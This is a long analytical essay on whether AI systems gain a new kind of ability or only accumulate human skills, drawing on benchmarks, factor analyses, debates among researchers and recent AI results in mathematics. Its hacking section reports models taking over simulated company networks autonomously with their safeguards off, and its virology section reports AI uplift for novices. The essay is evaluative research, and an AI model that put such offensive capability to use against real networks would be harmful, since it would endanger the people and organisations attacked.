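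Computing power is another possible bottleneck, because researchers need it to run experiments. Economists often describe such cases with the formula Fourati uses, applied here to research labour and computing power. If the two have equal weight, and AI makes labour unlimited while computing power stays the same, research becomes at most twice as fast when $p$ is −1, about six times as fast when it is −0.4, and 32 times as fast when it is −0.2. When $p$ is 0 or more, the speed-up has no limit. The accumulation view relies in large part on running more copies of a model, which increases only the labour.

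Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2025 that a shortage of computing power would slow AI research only at a late stage, partly because AI researchers could learn more from each experiment. The same year, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. One version of their model implied that labour can replace it easily, so a shortage would not limit progress, but a version that allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models implied that labour can hardly replace it at all. The available data could not show which version was right.

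### What a few copied abilities are worth

Critics of Expertium's argument object that a few exceptional abilities give a person little power. A camera already provides something like Stephen Wiltshire's memory for a skyline, and a chess engine on a phone beats Magnus Carlsen. Someone who secretly used both could win chess tournaments and draw cities accurately, but would be no closer to ruling the world. Readers of the post also pointed out that Guzmán had money and allies.

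The Russian revolutionary Sergei Nechayev is a better example of skill without money. Imprisoned in a St Petersburg fortress, he won over his guards by talking to them, and by about 1880 they were carrying his letters to revolutionaries outside. But he too needed allies to act on what he wrote, and he died in prison.

Expertium's defenders reply that a person with one extreme skill is part of ordinary life, but a system with all such skills at once, in as many copies as its owner could pay for, would be something new. Governments and large companies are the closest thing we have. They employ people with thousands of different skills and are far more powerful than any single employee. But they can't copy their best negotiator, and their staff spend much of their time coordinating with each other. An AI with money could also hire people to supply whatever it lacked.

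Both sides can be right if tasks need several skills at once. Suppose each valuable task needs ten skills, picked at random from a long list. A system with half the skills on the list could do only 0.1% of the tasks. With 90% of the skills it could do 35%, and with 99% it could do 90%. Copying the skills of five remarkable people would then make almost none of the tasks possible, while adding the last few missing skills would make more tasks possible than all the earlier skills combined. Real tasks don't draw on skills at random, and many also need money, legal authority or other people's trust. Skill can help a system gain these but can't replace them.

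### Hacking

Breaking into a company's network takes many different skills, one after another, and software has provided some of them for decades. Automatic scanners can find known weaknesses, but people still have to do most of the work of a complex attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. One of these is small and weakly defended, and taking it over requires 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps (50%) and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 (69%). But Opus 4.6 never took over the whole network, while Mythos Preview did so in three of its ten attempts and was the first model to succeed. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would have to complete each step about 96% of the time to take over the network in three of ten attempts.

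*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published in December 2026, reports results on a network that its staff had hardened without deliberately planting any way in. Both models took it over without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. The conditions favoured the models, since nobody was defending the network, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

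The jump from never to always doesn't show how much the individual skills improved, since a combined ability can appear suddenly even when the skills behind it improve steadily. The newer models also did original security research along the way, but human security researchers do that too, so it is not a new kind of ability under the first of the three tests.

This case favours Expertium's defenders on the question of copied abilities. Specialists already had skills of these kinds, and tools supplied some of them, but a single system that combined them could take over a whole network cheaply and without human help. The case doesn't show whether such a system could do the same against an alert security team, which may have AI as well.

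### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The gap between knowing and doing is much larger in biology. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published a test of difficult practical questions about virology. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly and outscored 94% of the experts. In 2026 researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio found that novices could gain much of this advantage by using models. On biology tasks done at a computer, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

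The research organisation Active Site tested whether the advantage carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on a series of standard tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models. Four of those 77 completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 without AI. On the cell-growing task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

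Nine people are too few to reveal a modest benefit, so the trial does not show that AI was useless. But if the fourfold gain on written tasks had carried over fully, about 20 people in the AI group would have completed the series. Lack of knowledge was probably not the main obstacle. A model can describe a procedure correctly, but a beginner still has to carry it out by hand and notice when something looks wrong.

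The models in that trial are well over a year old. Newer ones may give better advice, and a model that could watch the work through a camera might catch mistakes as they happen. The result also applies only to novices. If Kremer's model is right, the same advice would be more useful to people who already have good laboratory skills, because they have fewer other weaknesses.

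## Whether one general ability lies behind the skills

If the last few missing skills matter most, then how a system gets them matters too. A system that has to learn each skill from data specific to that skill will have gaps wherever its developers had no data, but one with a general ability to work things out could fill most of those gaps by itself. The accumulation view fits best with the idea that intelligence is a large collection of skills. Many defenders of the new-ability view expect one central ability, which a machine could have to a much higher degree than people do.

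### Many tools or a few deep patterns

The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence is a large collection of tools, each useful for only some tasks. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compares it to the know-how in schools, companies and whole industries, where most of the value lies in many specific tools and little of it in the few most general ones. He adds that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, and he sees no reason why intelligence should be different.

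Hanson suspects that people who disagree with him have an academic picture of intelligence. They think of the mathematician John von Neumann and assume he was better than others in about five core ways rather than 100,000 small ones. Hanson said his view of intelligence could be changed by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, or by evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

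Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has debated Hanson since 2008, thinks skills depend mostly on a few deep patterns of problem-solving. People have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars, yet they can design them. He says a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted it to, because the tasks have so much in common. He thinks proving theorems and manipulating people also have far more in common than most of us realise.

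In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed this with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two abilities share will overestimate how easily a machine could have one without the other. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead people to lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

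They disagreed more about language models. Yudkowsky regarded OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 as a huge collection of memorised, shallow patterns, and suspected that larger networks of the same type would not be enough for general intelligence. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum, in which a model that memorises more and more patterns has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, so it gradually builds up a picture of the world. He expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, programming and many kinds of research while still lacking traits that its training had not rewarded, such as staying coherent for weeks.

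Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks very unlikely. It also counts against his position that a single training procedure has turned out to teach a model thousands of tasks. Yudkowsky admitted in 2021 that GPT-3 generalised more, with less built-in structure, than even he had argued it would. But a single training procedure could still produce many separate abilities. In the quantization theory, one simple procedure teaches a network thousands of separate pieces of knowledge. Hanson may therefore have been right that such systems would consist of many separate parts, though wrong about how developers would build them.

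Ngo's prediction has held up fairly well, since models became strong at mathematics and code while still weak at long-term memory and judgement. Yudkowsky's is harder to test, because he accepted that a shallow system might prove a famous open conjecture through broad memory and deep search alone. Even a major proof would therefore not show that a machine had learned the deep patterns he has in mind.

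### Having skills and acquiring them

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill from intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can get a system to reach almost any level of skill, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

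In people, expertise hardly spreads from one field to another, but a talent for learning may. In *There are only four skills*, Habryka reports from years of running a small organisation that clever people can learn almost any job, and that someone good at one technical task can become expert at another within six months. Several readers with long experience in engineering replied that he underestimates experts, who know which problems matter and which approaches will fail. This evidence is informal. Both sides could be right if general ability determines how fast people learn and experience determines how far they get.

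A system could have every human skill and still be slow to learn a new one. Learning to sex chicks from only five examples would be harder to reconcile with the accumulation view, because neither speed nor copying would explain it. Today's models are far from this, because they are typically trained on far more examples than any person could see.

### One factor in the scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. This factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation among people, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

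Researchers can run the same analysis on AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In a common version, the first factor is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, this factor accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With twelve unrelated benchmarks, that is 8%. With twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, it is 81%.

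Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject is a good guide to its rank in another.

The first factor analyses of language models disagreed about how many factors there are. Kearns (2026) describes two of them in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, while Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 2024 with a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Krakauer's paper also found one. The most recent replication is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026).

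| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, partly because the first factor tends to explain a larger share of the variance when there are few benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* included tests of vision and computer use, and found that the first factor explained only about half of the variance.

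The factor exists partly because newer models are better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the factor's variation. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first factor's share fell only from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been breaking up since late 2024, when models that reason at length arrived. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% to 64%. But the 64% comes from only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has one dominant factor. Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and took the remaining correlations, which averaged −0.24, as a sign of specialisation beneath it. But arithmetic alone would produce about that average. If five scores contribute about equally to a factor, the remainders after subtracting it must add up to roughly zero, which makes their average correlation about −¼.

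A model's average score is also a good predictor of its results on benchmarks left out of the average. Zhu predicted models' results on benchmarks of professional work from their results on other benchmarks. The average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%.

### How separate skills can produce one factor

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. In the same way, rich countries tend to have better hospitals, roads and universities than poor ones because money pays for all three. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

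The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had pointed out the statistical problem by 1916. Suppose there are $N$ tiny skills, and a model has or lacks each one independently of the others. Each benchmark draws on a random fraction $f$ of them, and a model's score is the number it has. Any two benchmarks then have about $f^2N$ skills in common, out of $fN$ each, so their correlation is about

$$r = \frac{f^2N}{fN} = f$$

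If each benchmark used 80% of the skills, the correlations would be about 0.8. With twelve benchmarks, the first factor would explain 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found, even though the model has no general ability.

An overlap of 80% seems too high for tests as different as coding and general knowledge. But a smaller overlap would be enough if all models learned the same quanta in roughly the same order and differed only in how many they had learned. A model that had learned more quanta would then do at least as well on every benchmark as one that had learned fewer, so the models' ranking would be the same on all of them. Models do train on much of the same text, and the experiments of Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that they learn simple tasks in a similar order. Model size matters too. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters,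 and when Kearns removed the effect of scale, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

The accumulation view therefore predicts a strong general factor, as does the view that a single general ability lies behind the skills. Mutualism, a theory that skills start out separate but help each other grow, also predicts one.

Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world in its second factor. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But the factor was only borderline significant. Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark of something unusual that no model has trained on, and see whether the general factor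 predicts the scores. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what models have trained on.

### Strange intelligence

In 2025, models that could work out where a holiday photograph was taken had trouble finding the stairs in Pokémon Red, a 1990s children's game with simple, blocky graphics. A LessWrong discussion, *What's up with AI's vision*, collected possible explanations. The internet has vast numbers of photographs labelled with their locations but few labelled screenshots of old games. Image models also tend to rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and pixel art has little texture. One reader noticed a similar oddity in photo location itself, when o3 tried to confirm a guess about a church in Finland by citing a picture of a church that looked nothing like it.

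The two skills are separate in models, which is evidence against a single visual ability, at least in the models of early 2025. They seem closely related to us because people who can see a landscape can also see a staircase.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect this kind of profile to last. They call an intelligence "strange" if it combines superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes on the same kind of task. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that no scale can rank all minds by it without arbitrary choices about which goals and environments count most. They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence. Puzzle-solving may go along with other abilities in people, but that doesn't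 mean it does in AI systems.

This is compatible with the factor analyses, which compare models only with each other. Models could be ranked almost perfectly on one scale and still have a profile of skills unlike any person's. Most people do very well on simple abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests.

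Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people aren't general either. Evolution specialised us for the tasks our ancestors had to do to survive, and we fail to notice our blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a program that is fairly easy to write. They propose that AI research aim for adaptability instead of generality, with systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any important task people do, and to do useful tasks people can't.

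Their case for specialised systems relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best at every possible problem. But nearly all possible problems are random noise that nobody needs to solve, and real problems share a lot of structure. Some narrow skills are also much easier to learn through broad training. And a system that could quickly learn anything important would have the kind of general ability that Chollet describes, so the proposal mostly renames the goal.

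The gaps have also been closing. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) notes that most of AI's impressive abilities are in areas where it was nearly useless five years ago. In 2021, AI could not do arithmetic reliably. What models can't do in a given year is therefore weak evidence about the limits of the approach. But the closing gaps do not by themselves show a general ability, since developers may be filling them one at a time.

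### Games without instructions

Chollet designed a series of tests, called ARC-AGI, to measure how well a system handles tasks it hasn't prepared for. The early versions are coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

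When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

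This result is the best evidence so far that models have something more general than a list of learned tasks. It came within eight months of the March scores and shows that those scores did not prove models incapable of handling unfamiliar situations. It also comes fairly close to the test that Epoch AI proposed, because the games are unlike most of the models' training data.

Astra's scores don't settle whether one general ability lies behind its skills, because developers knew about the test and could have trained models on similar games. The 30-point gap between its two scores also shows that the software around a model matters a great deal. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge and experience into account, and Astra had far more of both than the people who solved the same games. Finally, because people can score 100% on the test, it can show only that a model has caught up with them,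 not that it has a general ability beyond theirs.

### Are people already universal?

Some thinkers argue that no new kind of ability beyond human intelligence could exist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares them to computers, which, beyond a fairly low threshold, can all run the same programs given enough memory and time. In his view, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people can make up for that with paper and computers. DragonGod, a writer on LessWrong, similarly argued that people, unlike chimpanzees, have crossed the threshold of universality and that there is no higher level to reach.

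If they are right, a person could eventually learn any machine ability once shown it, and the new-ability view fails the second of the three tests. But learning it could take a very long time. A language model with 6 billion parameters does about 12 billion multiplications and additions for each word or fragment it writes. A person who did one every second without sleeping would need about 380 years per word, and might still understand nothing about the answer. So the fact that people can follow any program doesn't show that they can understand whatever it does.

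DragonGod's readers raised a similar problem about memory. No finite object is a truly universal computer, since some programs are too large for it. With unlimited memory, an ant's brain might be universal too, though nobody expects ants to learn physics. Defenders can reasonably reply that universality is a property of how people think rather than of the brain's hardware. But then the theory of computation can't establish the claim, and we would need evidence about human thinking.

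Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have both defended the generality of the brain by saying that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with the limits they actually have, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that assigns yes or no to every setting of 100 switches must cover $2^{100}$ settings, so writing out an arbitrary rule would take about $10^{30}$ entries. Neither a person nor a computer could store that table. The argument shows that people aren't universal in practice, but not that a machine would understand useful things that we can't.

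Another reader asked where universality begins, and whether a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 could understand anything, given enough time. If there is a sharp boundary, defenders of universality should be able to say roughly where it is and why ten more points make the difference. If universality is a matter of degree, something could be more universal than the cleverest person.

Whether a system counts as "universal" also depends on the task. Deutsch gives the example of number systems: our digits can express any whole number, while some older notations ran out of symbols. But a system that can write every whole number still needs something extra to write fractions. Similarly, people may be universal in the ways they have thought to check but still have limits they can't notice.

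Many of DragonGod's critics accepted that an AI's advantage might be only quantitative but thought this made little practical difference. If people would need centuries to understand a plan that a machine carries out this year, being able to understand it eventually doesn't help them. The accumulation view can account for this case, because the machine's advantage is speed.

### What separates people from chimpanzees

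The oldest argument for a new kind of ability compares humans with chimpanzees. If a modest change in the brain took our ancestors from using sticks to building helicopters, another might produce abilities as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a chimpanzee's. The argument's strength depends on what the change was.

According to AI Impacts, Hanson attributes humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. He thinks a person who grew up without it would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his account, our ancestors became slightly better at watching others, copying them, controlling their hands and making distinct sounds. At some point this let them accumulate inventions from one generation to the next, which led to the rest of humans' advantage. He adds that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture.

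Ngo's explanation is similar, though he gives more weight to the brain, which is about three or four times as large in people as in chimpanzees. He thinks chimpanzees could do many manual jobs if they were raised in a rich culture and had our inborn tendency to pay attention to language and imitate others. Researchers have raised a few chimpanzees in human families, and one, Washoe, learned some sign language. Ngo finds these results moderately impressive but very uncertain, and researchers have no way to give a chimpanzee a human child's interest in copying adults.

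Ngo points out that if culture explains most of the gap, we should not expect the same leap from AI, because language models learn from human culture from the start. They might still develop a better form of culture, since models can be copied without loss, whereas much is lost when people pass on knowledge. The researcher Carl Shulman added that more reliable reasoning could have a disproportionate effect by itself, because long chains of steps fail easily.

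Yudkowsky sees the gap as evidence that better cognitive machinery can make an enormous difference. Some of DragonGod's readers supported this view with an argument about timing. On an evolutionary scale, people built civilisations almost as soon as they were clever enough, because any earlier ancestors who were clever enough would have done it first. We are therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, and we have no reason to think we are near the maximum. This is a good argument that much greater intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show that there is another threshold above us with an effect as large as culture's.

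We can't rule out a new kind of ability just because AI seems to be ahead of people only in degree. Someone watching apes a few million years ago would have had no reason to pick out slightly better copying as the trait that would change the world. But if Hanson is right, human culture grew out of abilities that other apes already had in weaker forms. By the third test, known skills would then explain much of the difference between people and chimpanzees, the example that defenders of the new-ability view use most often.

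## Whether AI's results in mathematics and research show a new kind of ability

Mathematics is the hardest test of the accumulation view because its famous open problems had remained unsolved despite experts' attempts. It is also a fair test because anyone with the training can read a proof and see which ideas and methods it uses. In April 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), no single AI result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough". Five weeks later an OpenAI model disproved one of the best-known conjectures in geometry, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

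Such results have three main explanations. The model may know more mathematics than any one person (breadth), it may try far more approaches (search), or it may have had a new idea. Breadth and search fit the accumulation view easily. A new idea can fit it too, because mathematicians also have new ideas. To support the new-ability view, a result would have to involve a kind of idea that people don't have, or a way of reaching ideas that people couldn't learn.

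### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, so there are about $2n$ pairs. Erdős noticed that some longer distances are much more common. Each point has 12 others at a distance of 5, because $5^2$ equals $3^2+4^2$ as well as $5^2+0^2$, and 32 others at a distance of $\sqrt{1105}$. Shrinking a large grid until $\sqrt{1105}$ becomes one unit therefore gives about $16n$ pairs. By using ever more common distances as the grid grows, Erdős got about

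$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that this was unavoidable. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. Some arrangements have at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed positive number.

The gain is tiny, but it is enough to disprove the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed gain. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which $\varepsilon$ is about $6\times10^{-38}$. At that value, $n$ would need about $5\times10^{36}$ digits for $n^{\varepsilon}$ to reach 2.

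The proof starts by treating the grid point $(a,b)$ as the number $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a number field, a system that extends ordinary arithmetic by adding solutions of equations. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to choose another number field and take larger and larger sets of points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains that this looks like a dead end because every field gives about the same count as Erdős's.

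The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and let the field grow more complicated. The points start in a lattice with more and more dimensions, and the construction flattens them onto the plane. This works only if the points don't spread too thinly as the dimensions increase and each field contains a great many numbers of size exactly 1. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build infinite towers of suitable fields. The numbers of size 1 come from a counting argument much like one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007. Other mathematicians had already used towers of this kind to pack spheres and design codes, but not for a problem about points on a plane.

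Breadth clearly mattered here. Thomas Bloom writes that a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove what Erdős believed, see promise in other number fields, and know enough class field theory (the part of number theory that supplies the towers) to finish. Few people met all four conditions. Jacob Tsimerman came close. He briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited complexity and considered letting the complexity grow, but found that "very scary". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one, but says they had no particular reason to look.

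Arul Shankar and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck disagreed somewhat about originality. Shankar called it a very "human" proof and concluded that current models can have original and ingenious ideas. Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that his company's model didn't invent anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

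### Measuring an idea by the hints it takes

Timothy Gowers, who also contributed to the *Remarks*, suggests a way to make such judgements more precise. Imagine the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty of finding the proof is roughly

$$2^k+t$$

because someone without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Gowers's first two hints for the unit distance problem are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best construction known. The third, which came from Sawin, is to try fields of increasing complexity while keeping the primes involved small. An expert might need a few more, but Gowers thinks the total is fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem of Erdős's would take many more hints, since it used several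 surprising ideas from elsewhere.

This helps to separate the three explanations. Breadth shortens the list of hints, since a model that knows the literature doesn't need to be told which theorem to look up. Search can also replace hints, but each bit doubles the attempts needed, so a million attempts replace about 20 bits and a billion replace about 30. A proof that needs 100 bits of hints would take about $10^{30}$ blind attempts, more than any computer could make.

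If the 100 bits consist of ten hints of ten bits each, and a searcher can recognise each hint as soon as it comes up, finding all ten takes only about 10,000 attempts, far fewer than a blind search would need. Successful search on a deep problem therefore requires some judgement about which steps are promising. Shankar saw signs of this judgement in the model's written reasoning. The model moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, spent most of its effort on finding a counterexample, and worked methodically once it had reached the crucial idea.

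### Faster search with a known technique

The hunt for elliptic curves of high rank shows what search can achieve without a new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2=x^3-2$. This equation has the solution $x=3$, $y=5$, and a classical geometric procedure turns that solution into others in fractions, such as $x=129/100$, $y=383/1000$. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

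In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve with a rank of at least 28. He built a family of curves with fairly high ranks, then searched it for curves with even higher ranks. By 2024 the record had risen by only one. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches using the technique he pioneered raised it from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).

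Three steps in about four months is remarkable after one step in 18 years. But a list of record curves can't show whether ranks have a limit, so that question remains open. If AI's other results all looked like this one, the accumulation view would have little to explain.

### A map that nobody can reverse

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is harder to attribute to search. A polynomial map takes several numbers and produces new ones using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are locally reversible, meaning that two different nearby inputs never give the same output. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map that is locally reversible everywhere must also be reversible as a whole, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

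On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that disproves this in three dimensions. His announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map and another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. With $u=1+xy$, the map turns $(x,y,z)$ into these three numbers:

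$$u^3z+y^2u(1+3u)$$

$$y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(1+3u)$$

$$2x-3x^2y-x^3z$$

Anyone can check by hand that the inputs $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all give $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Knowing the output is therefore not enough to tell which input produced it.

Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) explains why blind search would probably never have found this map. To be locally reversible, a map must have a Jacobian determinant, which is a polynomial, equal to a non-zero constant. For a map like this one, that polynomial could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, and all their coefficients must be zero, but the map has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust.

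Mathematicians soon found a simpler way to understand the example. Multiplying $t-1$ by $(t-2)(t-3)$, $t-2$ by $(t-1)(t-3)$, or $t-3$ by $(t-1)(t-2)$ gives the same cubic polynomial, with roots 1, 2 and 3. But someone who already knows roughly what the factors were can recover them exactly, because a small change can't swap one root for another. Multiplication is therefore locally reversible, as long as the two factors share no root, but not globally.

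The rest of the proof reduces this construction to three dimensions and shows that the set of allowed inputs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this equivalence but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

Fortune (2026) wrote that AI was "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". Tao published his explanation the same day, using mostly algebra that predates computers. The hint "consider multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one" is short, but it would have surprised most experts, and Gowers thinks surprising hints should count for more than their length suggests. We can't tell from the finished map whether Fable started from this picture or got there through algebra. This matters for the third test because we can name the skills needed to explain why the map works, but not the ones Fable used to find it.

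### A transformation that leaves nothing in place

When a globe turns, its axis stays in place. Similarly, if we allow complex numbers, every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space maps at least one line into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether this extends to Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum mechanics. Must every linear transformation that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero?

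Per Enflo and Charles Read showed in the 1980s that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no for Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. For Hilbert space, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of "yes" in 2013 but withdrew it after a gap was found, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Enflo also claimed a proof of "yes" in 2023. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample, so the answer for Hilbert space is also no.

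Claude built its transformation as the limit of transformations on larger and larger finite blocks. The paper acknowledges that Claude drew on a construction OpenAI had produced in October for an easier problem. Claude read that construction nine days before completing its own proof. OpenAI had kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with the transformation, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. Any such projection picks out a part of the space that the transformation maps into itself, which a solution to the harder problem had to rule out. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances.

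Researchers often take a new construction, look for what stops it from proving more, and change that part. The hint might be as short as "join the blocks instead of separating them", though an expert would still have had to work out how. Human specialists had only weeks to try the same step, so we don't know how many would have found it.

This result is also unusual because one company's AI built on the work of another's. After many such rounds, the "known skills" in the third test could include techniques that no person invented. The accumulation view would then depend on whether people can still learn them. In this case they could. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation within days. Anthropic had also written a formal version of the proof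 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Go Check Yourself ran that version through three independent checkers, and all three accepted it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the spacing of the prime numbers depends on where the zeta function equals zero. He hypothesized that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians tried for more than 160 years to prove this, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

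AI's first advance here was to prove part of the statement. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude combined two recent lines of work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Anthropic describes the decisive step as having the "courage" to treat a whole space of functions at once, including the part where the helpful sign is reversed.

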